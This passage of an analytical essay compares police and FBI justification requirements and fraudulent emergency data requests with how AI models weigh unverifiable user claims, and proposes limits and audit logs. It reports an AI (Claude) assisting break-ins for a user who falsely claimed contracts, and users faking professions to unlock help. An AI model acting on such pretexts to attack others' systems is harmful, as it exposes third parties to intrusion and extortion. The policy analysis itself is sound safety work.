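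Mummolo looked at about 830,000 stops between 2008 and 2015 in which officers suspected someone of illegally possessing a weapon. Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of these stops, a rate that had been stable for several years. The rate rose abruptly on the day of the order, by 1 to 5 percentage points depending on the calculation.

### Was it the order?

In one version of Mummolo's model, the chance that a stop finds a weapon is

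*P* = *α* + *τM* + *β*₁*d* + *β*₂*Md*

*d* is the number of days since the order (negative before it), and *M* is 0 before the order and 1 from that day on. The two *β* terms let the hit rate follow different trends before and after the order, so *τ* measures only the sudden jump.

In this version, the jump is 3.0 percentage points. Comparing the averages before and after the order gives 5.1 points, but that also includes the effects of everything else that changed by the end of 2015, including the city's defeat in *Floyd*, a new mayor and a new police commissioner. The most flexible version, which allows for curved trends, the time of year and the day of the week, gives 1.0 point, which is still a rise of more than a quarter from 3.5%.

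The method assumes that nothing else affecting the hit rate changed on the same day. New Yorkers are unlikely to have changed how they carried weapons overnight. Officers also had little time to prepare, because the order came one day after the *Floyd* plaintiffs asked the court for almost the same reform. Their lawyer called it "gamesmanship", while Hall testified that the timing was a coincidence. The approaching trial may also have made officers more cautious, but it would be odd for that to happen suddenly on March 5.

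The hit rate rose because officers made fewer stops. They made about 108 fewer weapon stops a day in the 100 days after the order than in the 100 days before, while the number that found a weapon hardly changed. Stops had also fallen sharply in 2012 without much effect on the hit rate, so making fewer stops wasn't enough by itself. After the order, officers seem to have given up mainly the stops least likely to find anything.

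Officers don't seem to have produced these figures by relabelling unsuccessful weapon stops as stops for other crimes, because stops for other crimes also fell and turned up weapons about as often as before. Officers could also have left more unsuccessful stops unreported. To check, Mummolo repeated the analysis for officers in uniform, who made about 70% of the stops and are easier for the public to identify in a complaint, and got nearly the same result. This makes underreporting a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because later audits found that officers often failed to report stops. Underreporting could explain the jump only if it increased suddenly in March 2013.

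Mummolo also interviewed six officers, several of whom said the order made them expect more scrutiny. One recalled thinking, "They're really watching us now." Six volunteers can't represent a force of more than 30,000, but their explanation fits the details of the order. Officers already had to write down a reason, though plaintiffs in *Floyd* had argued that they often didn't. Under the order, a supervisor would now receive the reason without having to ask for it.

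The study is strong evidence about the first days and weeks after the order. It can't show how much of the later improvement the order caused, because so much else changed. Mummolo found no evidence that the order closed the racial gaps in hit rates. There were signs that the improvement was larger for white suspects and in areas with more white residents, but the estimates close to the date of the order were too imprecise to confirm this.

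### Supervisors who approve almost everything

After *Floyd*, the court appointed an independent monitor to check whether the New York police's stops were lawful. In the latest quarterly audit, the monitor examined 405 stop reports from the last three months of 2025 (Denerstein, 2026, *Thirty-Second Report*). The department's own audit section, the local commands and the officers' immediate supervisors also assessed stops from that period.

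| Who assessed the stops | Stops found unlawful | Frisks found unlawful | Searches found unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed monitor | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Department's audit section | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| Local commands | 7% | 16% | 11% |
| Immediate supervisors | 2% | 8% | 8% |

Supervisors caught at most about two in nine of the stops that the monitor found unlawful. They did worse in the first half of 2025, when they found 1% of stops unlawful and the monitor found 11%, according to *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (Denerstein, 2026). The officers who told Mummolo that supervisors would read their notes closely seem to have been wrong, at least about the supervisors of 2025. The order may have worked at first because officers expected strict review, but that expectation probably fades if nobody ever sends a report back.

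Supervisors have the most unlawful stops to catch when the officer's own observations are the only basis for a stop. In the last quarter of 2025, the monitor judged lawful 95% of stops that began with a radio call, all 31 that began with information from a witness or complainant in person, and 83% of those that officers initiated themselves. It judged only 57% of the searches during officer-initiated stops lawful. A caller's description gives an officer a stronger basis for a stop than a hunch does, and gives a reviewer something to compare with the officer's account.

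Specialised units, which mostly initiate their own stops, also had lower rates of lawful stops and searches than ordinary patrols. Amsterdam News (2026) reports that 83% of their stops and 62% of their searches in 2025 were lawful, compared with 94% and 79% for patrol officers and other non-specialised units. In violation of court orders, the department also failed to audit the stops of one kind of specialised unit, the Community Response Teams, between 2023 and March 2026, even though audits of these stops were the most likely to find problems.

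The share of reported stops that the monitor judged lawful hasn't clearly improved over more than two years of quarterly audits. Since the third quarter of 2023, it has ranged from 86% to 94%, and it was 91% in the latest quarter. Each audit covers only a few hundred stops, so some of the variation is chance.

### Stops that leave no report

The monitor's figures for lawful stops cover only those that officers reported. To find unreported stops, the monitor's team watches body-camera recordings and checks whether each stop has a report. In the last quarter of 2025, it found 38 stops, seven of which (18%) officers hadn't reported. The share was 29% the quarter before, according to NYPD Monitor (2026), but the samples are too small to read much into the difference.

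NYPD Monitor estimates that officers failed to report over 5,500 stops in 2025, or 18% of stops, down from 40% in 2022. In the sample of recordings that the monitor's team watched, 26% of stops had no report. Officers label each recording by the type of encounter, and the team watched a fixed number with each label, which gave unusual types too much weight. The 18% estimate adjusts for how common each label was across the city.

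Those missing reports could considerably change the estimated share of stops that are unlawful. If 9% of reported stops are unlawful and unreported stops are unlawful at the same rate, the overall share is also 9%. If all the unreported stops are unlawful, it is about 25%. The true share is probably somewhere in between, since officers may skip a report because they are busy, don't realise that an encounter counted as a stop, or know they had no good reason for the stop.

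Body cameras have the same weakness as reports, because an officer has to switch them on. The monitor doesn't estimate how many stops officers made with their cameras off. ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), a separate study in which judges reviewed the recordings, also found many missing reports. Officers filed none for 23% of the people stopped in encounters the officers themselves had labelled as stops. The judges also found that supervisors very rarely identified unlawful stops.

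### Typing a reason to search the FBI's data

FBI staff also need a reason to search for Americans in communications collected under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person, which also captures messages from Americans in touch with them. FBI staff may search this data for an American's name or email address only to find foreign intelligence, and only if they have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some. The person who runs a search usually knows best why they ran it.

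*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general, describes how the FBI came to record these reasons. In 2018 the court that oversees the programme found that the FBI's repeated improper searches were inconsistent with the law and the Constitution. The court also noted that three other intelligence agencies made their staff write down why they were searching for an American, while the FBI did not.

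From 2019, FBI staff had to give a reason before they could open the results. They could write their own or pick one from a drop-down menu, which included options such as the person being the subject of an investigation. Serious violations continued, including searches on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and on people arrested during the protests of summer 2020. In September 2021 the court questioned whether choosing from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts. The menu had much the same flaw as New York's tick-boxes, because a user could give an acceptable reason without saying anything about the person they were looking up.

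That autumn the FBI replaced the menu with a box in which users had to explain the specific facts behind each search for an American. Since June it had already required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, because one bad decision about a batch could produce thousands of violations. In June and August it had also changed its systems to search the Section 702 data only if the user chose to include it. Previously the systems included the data automatically, and some staff had searched it without knowing.

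| Year | Reported searches for Americans | Changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Opt-in, lawyer's approval for large batches, free-text reasons |
| 2022 | About 200,000, or 119,383 | Senior approval for searches about politicians and other sensitive subjects |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Escalating penalties for repeated negligence |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval before every search for an American, and an audit of each one afterwards |
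| 2025 | 7,413 | |

The 119,383 figure comes from an official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The larger figure for 2022 comes from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which explains that the FBI later stopped counting searches and began estimating the number of Americans it had searched for. This change presumably explains the two figures. It also makes the fall since 2021 look larger than it was, although there clearly was a fall.

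Most of that fall is weak evidence on whether giving reasons makes people more careful. The biggest drop, from millions to about 200,000, followed the switch to opt-in, which would have removed accidental searches even without a requirement to give reasons. The drop between 2023 and 2024 is more informative because the counting method seems to have stayed the same. The main change was an April 2024 law requiring a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American in advance. Staff evidently made far fewer searches when they had to ask first, but we can't tell from the totals whether the searches they gave up were improper.

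As far as auditors could tell, most of the remaining searches were proper. DOJ OIG found that the widespread improper searching of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped. Most violations that Justice Department lawyers still found were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. *Section 702 By the Numbers* gives a compliance rate of 98.9%. In an earlier statement, which HSToday reposted, the FBI put compliance at 96% after the reforms of 2021 and 2022 and called that a 14% improvement on the internal auditors' first result.

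The Justice Department's inspector general relied on department lawyers' judgements rather than examining individual searches itself, and its review covered only the first year under the new law. It declined to conclude that the FBI's problems were over.

The 98.9% also applies only to searches that the FBI had labelled as searches for Americans. In 2021 Justice Department lawyers found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches. In over 90% of these, staff had marked an American as a non-American, so the search bypassed the extra requirements.

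A more serious gap came to light in August 2024. The FBI's main search system had a filter that let staff find people who had been in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. The FBI hadn't treated this as a search, so staff who used the filter to read Americans' messages probably had no approval and recorded no reason, and nobody audited what they did. The FBI disabled the filter in early 2025. Just Security points out that the official totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore incomplete, and that the Justice Department lacked the historical data to determine whether the uncounted searches were lawful. This could have happened without bad faith, because the rules applied to what the software logged as a search, which didn't include use of the filter.

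### What makes a review work?

New York police and FBI staff began writing specific reasons instead of ticking boxes or choosing from menus, and their behaviour improved. Other changes came at the same time, so neither case shows how much the written reasons contributed. Written reasons can also be uninformative. Officers in England and Wales had to write out their grounds, but in 2013 inspectors found more than a quarter of the records inadequate. Specific reasons have the advantage that a reviewer can reject them, but this depends on someone reading them.

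The timing of the written reason may matter too. FBI staff had to give their reasons before seeing the results of a search, so they couldn't adjust them to fit what they found. New York's officers hand in their notes at the end of a shift, so an officer who has found a knife can describe a suspicious bulge more confidently than they could have before the search. No study here tests the effect of timing, and New York's hit rate rose even though officers wrote their reasons afterwards. The main reason to ask in advance is that it takes little effort and removes an obvious way to cheat. A body camera offers some of the same protection, because it records what happens before anyone knows how the stop will end.

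The evidence on who should review stops is stronger. In New York, supervisors were the reviewers closest to the officers and the most lenient, approving 98% of stops. A sergeant works with the officers every day and may have encouraged the stops. Denerstein describes commanding officers who excused problem behaviour by calling the officer an "active cop".

However, a reviewer can also be an insider. The department's audit section used to find far fewer violations than the monitor did. After the two teams worked together on the audit section's methods, its results moved much closer to the monitor's, although in late 2025 it still found less than half as many unlawful frisks. Insiders can apparently learn to judge strictly if an outsider regularly checks the same kind of work and shows them where they differ.

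Finding a violation achieves little if no one acts on it. In the first half of 2025, the audit section found 305 unlawful stops. Local commands took no action on 97 and rejected the auditors' finding in another 29. They responded with instruction in 150 cases and with discipline in only eight.

Southern Brooklyn's experience suggests that officers report stops more reliably when they are penalised for failing to. In December 2024 senior officials called in the area's commanders to explain why officers were not reporting stops. The commanders responded mostly with instruction and retraining, and at a second meeting in January the problems were much the same. By a third meeting in March 2025, commanders had disciplined or moved officers who repeatedly failed and had disbanded one team. Reviewers now found only two encounters, 1% of those they checked, with a missing report or consent form.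 The improvement didn't last once commanders again stopped disciplining repeat offenders, which is why the officials called them back a fourth time in January 2026. This evidence comes from one area without a comparison group, and commanders who know that a review is coming will try harder for a few weeks.

Comparing reasons with results also tests the reviewers' judgement. In late 2025, 38% of the stops that New York's monitor judged lawful led to an arrest, compared with 5% of those it judged unlawful. The gap suggests that reviewers can tell stronger grounds for suspicion from weaker ones, but it is partly due to radio calls, which make a stop more likely both to be lawful and to end in an arrest. For stops that officers initiated, the figures were 18% and 8%. The reviewers may also have known how each stop ended, and it's easier to accept an officer's suspicion after it has proved right.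 Hiding the outcome until the reviewer has judged the reason would remove that problem.

A review that isn't tied to results can turn into a check on paperwork. Denerstein criticises the oversight plans of New York's commands for focusing on whether officers turned on their cameras and filed forms on time, rather than on whether the stops were lawful and free of racial bias. The FBI's compliance rate is similarly limited because it measures how often searches met the rules, but not how often they found anything useful.

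Finally, somebody has to look for actions that left no record, using a source that the person under review doesn't control. New York's monitor has found thousands of missing reports by checking camera footage, though the footage is far from perfect. At the FBI, Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter, but by then nobody could reconstruct how staff had used it. It would have been much easier to log every way of opening the data from the start, whether or not it counted as a search.

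### What does scrutiny cost?

The paperwork can be light. Under New York's 2013 order, the extra work was photocopying notes that officers were already supposed to write and having a supervisor read them. Outside oversight costs more. In a news story reposted by NYC PBA, the city's police union, an official put the cost of the monitoring team at more than $15 million, plus $11 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers. Checking every record is practical only when there are few. The FBI's 7,413 searches in 2025 come to about 30 per working day, but nobody could have read 3.4 million explanations with the same care.

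Even with fewer searches to review, the FBI's internal audit office has had more than a dozen vacant posts at a time. DOJ OIG also found that this office and the Justice Department's lawyers were both reviewing every search for an American, and thought some of that effort unnecessary. It still wanted the lawyers to keep reviewing them all, because the internal office lacked the expertise to do so alone.

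Critics of oversight worry more that it discourages useful work. One officer told Mummolo that the order was making people avoid situations they would have dealt with a few years earlier. If the 108 weapon stops a day that officers gave up would have found weapons at the average rate, officers missed nearly four weapons a day. Mummolo's simplest comparison rules out a loss that large. But if one in 100 of those stops would have found a weapon, the loss would be about one a day, which is too small for that comparison to rule out. So the order probably led police to miss a few weapons a day at most, while sparing about a hundred people a day a stop that would have found nothing.

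The number of weapons officers found did fall substantially over the following months and years, but Mummolo can't say how much of this was a delayed effect of the order. Homicides didn't jump when the order took effect and stayed near their lowest level in decades, although they might have fallen further if the stops had continued. These results give little support to the claim that closer scrutiny made New York more dangerous.

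The evidence about the FBI is much thinner. Several officials told DOJ OIG that they were highly concerned about the decline in searches, because staff might be skipping searches they should run and so missing threats. Some spoke of "audit fatigue" and blamed the burden of records and approvals and the fear of discipline for an honest mistake. Their worry is plausible, since staff who can be penalised for a bad search but not for a missed one have good reason not to search. But DOJ OIG didn't investigate why searches had declined, and the officials gave only impressions, with no count of missed threats. The number of searches then rose by about a third in 2025, so staff can't have stopped searching the data altogether.

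In Just Security, a group that includes critics from the Brennan Center proposes that a judge approve searches for Americans' communications in advance. The judge would refuse a weak request, and the agent would have no need to fear discipline later. The group says courts could handle the work now that there are so few searches. Someone with no stake in the search would then make the decision, but the process would be slower, and the judge would still depend on facts supplied by the agent.

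Patrick Hendry, the president of New York's police union, says officers on the street have taken most of the punishment for a problem they didn't create, and that the monitor should concentrate on managers and supervisors. Denerstein's reports partly support him. Denerstein mainly faults supervisors who approve unlawful stops and commanders who ignore the auditors, and calls for disciplining them as well as officers who repeatedly break the rules.

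## Does the comparison with policing hold for AI models?

The New York officers and most of the FBI staff in the previous section were explaining searches they themselves had decided to make. A chatbot user can only ask for help, and the model decides whether to give it under rules the developer wrote, so the person with a reason to lie doesn't also judge the explanation.

Separating the user who gives the reason from the model that acts on it ought to make AI exceptions easier to control, because the model can reject a weak reason before anything happens. An FBI supervisor who has to approve a search can do the same, but can also open the case file or question the agent, while a model often has only the user's word. The separation also makes mistakes harder to correct. A police force can discipline one officer for both a false statement and the search it was meant to justify. If someone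 falsely claims to be a nurse, the developer can close that person's account, but the model will keep accepting the same claim from other users until the developer changes the model.

The victim's position also differs, because someone searched by an officer in the street knows about it and can complain, even if few do. The victim of a false claim to a chatbot may be a relative or a company in another country, and may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

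### Who owes an explanation?

Police officers have to give reasons because they use the force of law against people who can't walk away. A user who reads about poisons hasn't yet done anything to anyone. Most people who look up medicines or extremist groups are presumably curious, worried or studying, and a librarian wouldn't ask them why. Making them explain themselves would put the burden on the weaker party, and the explanations would often reveal an illness or trouble at home.

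Asking for proof instead of an explanation has its own risks. *data breach*, a collection of posts by Masnick, Cushing and Bode on the website Techdirt, describes a breach reported in September 2026 in which hackers had access for over a year to an identity-verification company's 153 million scans of driving licences.

The user's interest in free inquiry counts for less when the answer gives the user power over somebody else. Someone who asks how burglars choose houses is much like a library reader, but a user who tells a coding agent to break into a company's network, and says the company has agreed, is more like a police officer seeking entry to a home. In the extortion campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, Claude helped carry out the break-ins for a user who claimed to have contracts. The comparison with policing is therefore strongest for agents that act on other people's systems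 and data, and weakest for ordinary questions.

### The same judgement in every conversation

Two police officers may judge the same story differently, but a widely used model applies roughly the same judgement to everybody. A pretext that works for one user will therefore probably work for others until the developer notices. A liar can also keep trying. If a pretext worked one time in ten, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

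Corrections to an AI model also reach every user at once. Police forces in England and Wales took years to improve their search records, while Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 within weeks of learning about a way around its safeguards. But the classifier also produced more false alarms, across all users at the same time.

Another advantage developers have over police forces is that they can replay a conversation. A developer that has kept a conversation can send it to the model again without the user's claim and compare the answers, whereas nobody can rerun a street stop to see whether the officer would have searched the same man without the "furtive movements". The developer would need to repeat the test several times because replies vary, and an agent's work is harder to replay if the system it was working on has changed. The comparison would show whether the claim made a difference,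 but not whether it was true. It also depends on keeping conversations that users may have good reasons to want deleted.

### Emergency data requests

The emergency data request is a closer parallel to AI exceptions than the street search. American police normally need a subpoena, court order or warrant to get a customer's records from a phone or internet company. *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services, L.L.C* (Elrod, 2017), a federal appeals court opinion, quotes an exception. A company may release records to a government body if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Police use this exception by sending an emergency data request.

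The company has to judge an outsider's claim quickly, and the customer isn't there to object. Malwarebytes' *Hackers fool major tech companies into handing over data* (2022) reports that the law doesn't generally compel the company to comply. It also quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as saying that police use these requests every day in real life-threatening emergencies. Figures that the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022) compiled in April 2022 show that companies usually comply.

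| Company | Period | Emergency requests | Share for which it released data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon (US requests) | Second half of 2021 | About 35,000 | 91% |
| Meta | First half of 2021 | 21,700 | Almost 80% |
| AT&T | Second half of 2021 | Nearly 19,000 | About 95% |
| Snapchat | Second half of 2021 | 3,533 | About 61% |
| Apple | Second half of 2020 | 1,162 | 93% (all of 2020) |

No figures exist for how many requests were fake. If one in 1,000 of Verizon's requests was fake, it received 35 fake requests in six months. If one in 100 was, it received 350. Its compliance rate could be 91% in either case. Snapchat's lower rate might mean that it checked more carefully or that it received weaker requests.

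### The impostors of 2021

On March 29, 2022, KrebsOnSecurity reported that criminals were breaking into police email accounts to send fake emergency requests. One teenager had advertised the service for $100 to $250 a request. The next day, Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Meta Gave Data to Hackers Who Forged Legal Requests* reported that both companies had given impostors customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in mid-2021. South China Morning Post's *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials* reported that the campaign began as early as January 2021 and that researchers suspected some of the hackers were minors. GigaLaw's *Tech Companies Duped Into Providing Personal Info in Fake Legal Requests* reported that Google, Snap, Twitter and Discord were also deceived, and that criminals used the data to harass and sexually extort minors.

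Discord told KrebsOnSecurity that it had confirmed the request came from a genuine police account and had learned only later that somebody had taken the account over. The check was accurate, but it couldn't show who was using the account or whether anybody was in danger.

A genuine officer's claim of an emergency can be doubtful too. In the case Elrod decided, a Louisiana detective was investigating a suspected arson. He called Verizon at about 3 p.m., more than eight hours after the fire, and said he needed to know where the suspect's phone had been that day, but not where it was now. He ticked "yes" on a form Verizon sent him to a question about danger of death or serious injury, and wrote that someone had set fire to the house with victims inside. Verizon then released several days of location and call records.

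A state judge later found that no emergency had justified getting the records without a warrant. The suspect sued Verizon and lost. The appeals court held that Verizon had reasonably relied on a signed form with a badge number and "was not required to verify" what the detective had certified. The two rulings are compatible because the first concerned the detective's conduct and the second concerned the company's. Together they leave a company with little legal reason to question an officer's account, and somebody may die if it refuses a request when the emergency is real.

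### Fake requests since 2022

On November 4, 2024, the FBI warned American companies that criminals were increasingly advertising fake emergency data requests and stolen government email accounts. *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) describes one seller who claimed to control government accounts from more than 25 countries, and another who charged $100 to teach the method. The FBI says criminals exploit the urgency of these requests to get companies to review them less carefully. It advises companies to look for altered signatures and for laws that don't match the country making the request, and to contact both the sender and the agency if in doubt. Contacting only the sender could be useless, since the impostor may be the one who replies.

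The warning describes a failed attempt in which somebody sent PayPal a false request about a child-trafficking investigation. The request cited a case number and a legal code, and PayPal turned it down. These details may have made the request look more official, but they also gave PayPal something to check.

In 2025 a federal court in Brooklyn sentenced two members of a group called ViLE to 27 and 25 months in prison. They had used an officer's stolen password to enter a federal database and then extorted people with what they found, according to the Justice Department's *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft*. QNS (2025) reports that one of them also used a Bangladeshi police account to get a subscriber's address and phone number from a social media platform by accusing the subscriber of child extortion.

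Verizon gave a stalker a woman's phone records after he sent it fake search warrants, Justice Department prosecutors said. According to 404 Media, the email address he used plainly didn't belong to a government, and he later drove to where he thought the woman lived, armed with a knife. A call to the court named on the warrant would probably have exposed the forgery. A judge sent the woman's lawsuit against Verizon to private arbitration in September 2025, according to Law360's *M.D. v. Verizon Communications, Inc. et al*, so it may never produce a public ruling on what Verizon should have checked.

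The weakness Discord described was still causing harm in September 2026. Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*, reports that the British financial company gave fraudsters customers' passport copies, selfies, bank statements and Bitcoin transactions. The fraudsters seem to have picked wealthy customers, many of them in the cryptocurrency business. Their email came from a real government domain and passed the technical checks on its origin, according to International Cyber Digest's *Revolut gave away customers' data* (2026). Revolut held the passports and selfies because it had used them to verify customers' identities. AI developers that collect such documents for verified access could face the same kind of request.

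### What the companies tried

Stamos recommended that companies call back to confirm requests and steer police towards dedicated portals, where a hijacked account is easier to spot, according to Android Authority. Verizon's 35,000 requests work out at about 190 a day. Checking them all at ten minutes a call would take about 32 staff hours a day, which a company of that size could manage. Reaching the right person is harder, because the United States has roughly 18,000 police jurisdictions and, as a former prosecutor told KrebsOnSecurity, nobody keeps a validated list of who is authorised to make these requests. Apple's guidelines allow but do not require it to contact the requester's supervisor, according to Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022).

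Kodex, a company founded by a former FBI agent, pools information about requesters across its customers. KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2022 that the system gave higher ratings to officials with a long record of valid requests and attached a warning to a first emergency request from an unfamiliar sender. Pooling helps with a problem no single company can solve, since an impostor may send the same story to many of them. Kodex's *Fraudulent emergency data requests* says the company has now verified 15,000 agencies and 150,000 investigators, though the document is its own sales material.

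404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* reports that criminals adapted by going after accounts on Kodex itself. TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal* reports that in September 2025 Google confirmed someone had created a fraudulent account on its own portal for police requests, but got no user data. A bill introduced in 2021 would have required digital signatures on court orders, but Congress hasn't passed it. It would have done little about emergency requests, which come without a court order.

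The parallel is also limited because only the phone company has a customer's call records, while a user can often find what a chatbot refuses to say somewhere else. A false emergency request to the phone company is therefore more damaging, but refusing a real one is also more serious. If a child is missing, the company may be the only one able to locate the phone. A chatbot is seldom the only help available in an emergency, so OpenAI can more easily justify telling its models not to relax strict rules when a user says lives are at stake.

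### Which lessons carry over?

The comparison holds best for how people adapt their accounts to the rules. New York officers ticked more boxes on their forms, and impostors moved from police email accounts to the portals meant to replace them. Neither change required anyone to have a better reason. A developer that reveals which professions or purposes unlock an AI model's help should expect more users to claim them, some of them falsely.

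In both settings, a reviewer also learns little from stock reasons. Real and fake emergency requests both have to assert a danger to life, so a company can't use the assertion to tell them apart. It has to get useful evidence elsewhere, such as from a call to the police station or the sender's history.

The people in charge also see a misleading selection of cases. Judges rarely hear about searches that found nothing, and phone companies can count the emergency requests they granted but not how many were based on lies. An AI developer has the same trouble counting the false claims its model accepted and the honest users who gave up after a refusal. It has less evidence than a police force, which at least knows whether a search found a knife.

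Constitutional standards for policing don't carry over to AI models, because American law requires suspicion about a particular person and a model can't judge separately the many people who send it the same words. A developer may therefore reasonably have the model refuse an honest nurse because of what others would do with the same answer. She loses some time and perhaps some useful information, but she isn't detained as she would be in a police stop.

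Deterrence doesn't carry over well either. Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at Berkeley, told KrebsOnSecurity that fake emergency requests would probably be more common if criminals didn't think them so risky. One of the ViLE members wrote to the other that they would all be raided one day. Someone who lies to a chatbot about being a nurse usually risks only losing an account. The police argument that searches discourage people from carrying guns has no close equivalent for AI models, because a user refused by one model can quietly try another.

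Finally, an officer has training, an oath and a career to lose, and most users offer the model none of these, which is a reason to trust a user's unsupported claim less at first than an officer's. But New York's officers were under pressure to make more stops, while most users have no reason to lie about why they are asking. The police records are good evidence of how explanations change when people need them to get something, but they don't show how many of a developer's users are lying.

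## How should the exceptions be limited, recorded and audited?

A developer that doesn't know how many of its users are lying can still limit what they can get by lying and check how its model responds to claims. Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of this. Other measures have only been proposed, and for the rest the best guide is what happened when police officers and FBI staff had to account for their searches.

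### Should a model ignore claims, trust them or wait for proof?

A liar can't fool a model that ignores unverifiable claims. Honest users don't have to mention an illness or an employer to get an answer, and people who explain themselves badly get the same help as people who do it well. The developer also has no exceptions to record. The case for ignoring claims gets stronger as partial answers improve, because honest professionals then lose less. It is hardest on someone like the nurse, who may need the part that a partial answer leaves out.

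Developers have reason to trust claims because most people who make them are probably honest. A security team responding to a break-in can't wait two days for approval, and a refusal may harm people whom counts of misuse don't include. The developer can watch for abuse and close accounts, much as Saxe recommends for cybersecurity. This is a good safeguard when misuse takes many steps, since monitoring may interrupt it, but it fails when a malicious user needs only one reply.

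If only verified claims can unlock restricted behaviour, the evidence comes from outside the conversation, and a named person or company has something to lose by lying. NTI's framework for biological tools takes this approach. But many honest users can't pass a check in time, and no check can confirm a user's purpose.

A developer can set different rules for different requests. Unverifiable claims are useful only when the help could do moderate harm, so the model can ignore them if the help is more dangerous than that and doesn't need them if it is safer. For requests in between, the model could trust a claim a little when the user wants information, but the developer could require proof before the model acts on somebody else's computer.

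### How far should a claim reach?

Some of the limits that follow from this are already in use, and others are inferences from the evidence on policing and AI models.

| Limit | Status |
|---|---|
| No claim unlocks the gravest help | Practised: OpenAI allows no good-cause exception for weapons instructions |
| A claim widens the answer by one step | Inferred from the damage a false claim can do |
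| A claim covers one task and then expires | Inferred from policing, where each search needs its own grounds |
| A claim doesn't carry over through memory | Inferred from tests in which irrelevant memories made models more compliant |
| Actions on real systems need more than words | Partly practised in Anthropic's access programme |

A developer needs a scale to limit a claim to one step. For medicines, the steps might be the warnings in a patient leaflet, the dose limits in a clinical reference book and a treatment plan for a particular patient. A user who says she is a nurse could then get the dose limits but not the plan. Several claims together should still unlock only one step. Otherwise a liar could reach the top of the scale by claiming a job, a permission and an emergency in one message.

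The exception should end with the task that justified it. If the nurse gets the dose limits for one prescription and then asks about an unrelated poison, the model should treat the second question as a new request. Under this rule, the criminal who claimed in 2025 to have testing contracts could no longer have relied on that claim when asking Claude for ransom notes.

Anthropic places similar limits on users it has vetted. It advises organisations to treat each grant of access like any other privileged access, to keep each tier in a separate workspace or role, and to give none to staff whose work doesn't involve security. API keys for Defense Access must expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, that tier won't accept API keys. If an organisation using the Claude Console exceeds its user limit for an upper tier, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within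 the limit. Access granted on an unverified claim should be shorter and narrower than this.

An assistant can use a remembered job to choose its vocabulary, but it shouldn't treat the memory as a standing permission. The nurse would have to mention her job again when it mattered, which takes a few seconds. Guo and colleagues reminded the model not to use memories as an excuse, but that may not be enough. A developer may need to keep stored claims out of the decision altogether, for example by having the model decide how much to reveal before it reads the user's history.

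OpenAI's April 2025 rules make an exception for translating text that a user supplies, but it covers only information, not actions. The same limit makes sense for exceptions based on user claims, because someone who lied to get an explanation would still have to act on it, while an agent that accepts a false authorisation may do the damage itself. Before an agent acts on somebody else's system, the developer could require a list of permitted targets and confirmation from their owner through a separate channel.

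Anthropic already applies a stricter limit to security firms that serve clients. In what the company calls a managed service, only the firm's staff prompt Claude, and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model, so a vetted firm can't pass its looser safeguards on to people Anthropic hasn't checked.

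### What belongs in a log entry?

A useful entry for an AI exception would be more specific than New York's tick-boxes or the FBI's menu, and would show a reviewer what difference the claim made. The nurse's entry might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | User says she is a ward nurse checking a prescription |
| Kind of claim | Profession and purpose |
| What it unlocked | Dose limits for two medicines |
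| Answer without the claim | Combinations to avoid and warning signs, without amounts |
| Model's reason | Question names a patient's current medicines and fits a prescription check |
| Later sign of misuse | None after 90 days |

Like FBI staff, the model should write its reason first. It should also record claims that unlock nothing, because auditors would otherwise have trouble finding honest users whom the model turned away.

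The hardest field to fill is the answer the model would have given without the claim. The developer can produce it by replaying the conversation with the claim removed, but that roughly doubles the computation needed for the reply, so it could do this for a random share of exceptions and leave the field empty in the rest. Comparing the two answers also tests the model's stated reason. If that reason is the user's profession, but the model repeatedly gives the same dose limits without it, reviewers know not to rely on the stated reason.

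A log will still miss any exception that the model doesn't recognise as one. The FBI's records had a similar gap, because staff read messages through a filter that nobody counted as a search. A separate system could catch missed exceptions by looking for user claims in a random sample of all conversations and checking whether each claim has a log entry.

Part of this record already exists. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, explains that when a classifier blocks a request, the response usually includes a policy category, such as cybersecurity or biology, and a short explanation. If another model takes over, the response names the model that answered and lists every attempt. An auditor could use these responses to count blocks by subject, but the documented format has no field for a user's claim, so the auditor couldn't tell from them whether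 explaining themselves helps nurses or security testers get answers.

### Can a model record reasons without demanding them?

If every exception needs a logged reason, a model may start asking users for one, but OpenAI's rules forbid it to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The model can meet both requirements by logging only what users volunteer. The entry records the model's own reason for widening the answer, which may come entirely from the rest of the conversation. If users had to explain themselves every time, many would learn to type the same stock phrase, which would be about as informative as "furtive movements".

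An agent that will act on somebody else's system is a harder case, because the developer needs to know who gave permission. OpenAI could narrow its ban so that the model may ask about authorisation but still not about motives. Or it could build the question into the product, as a form that users complete before the agent starts work. Everyone who wants that kind of help would then answer the same questions, so the model wouldn't have to pick out users whose requests sound suspicious.

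### The privacy cost of a log

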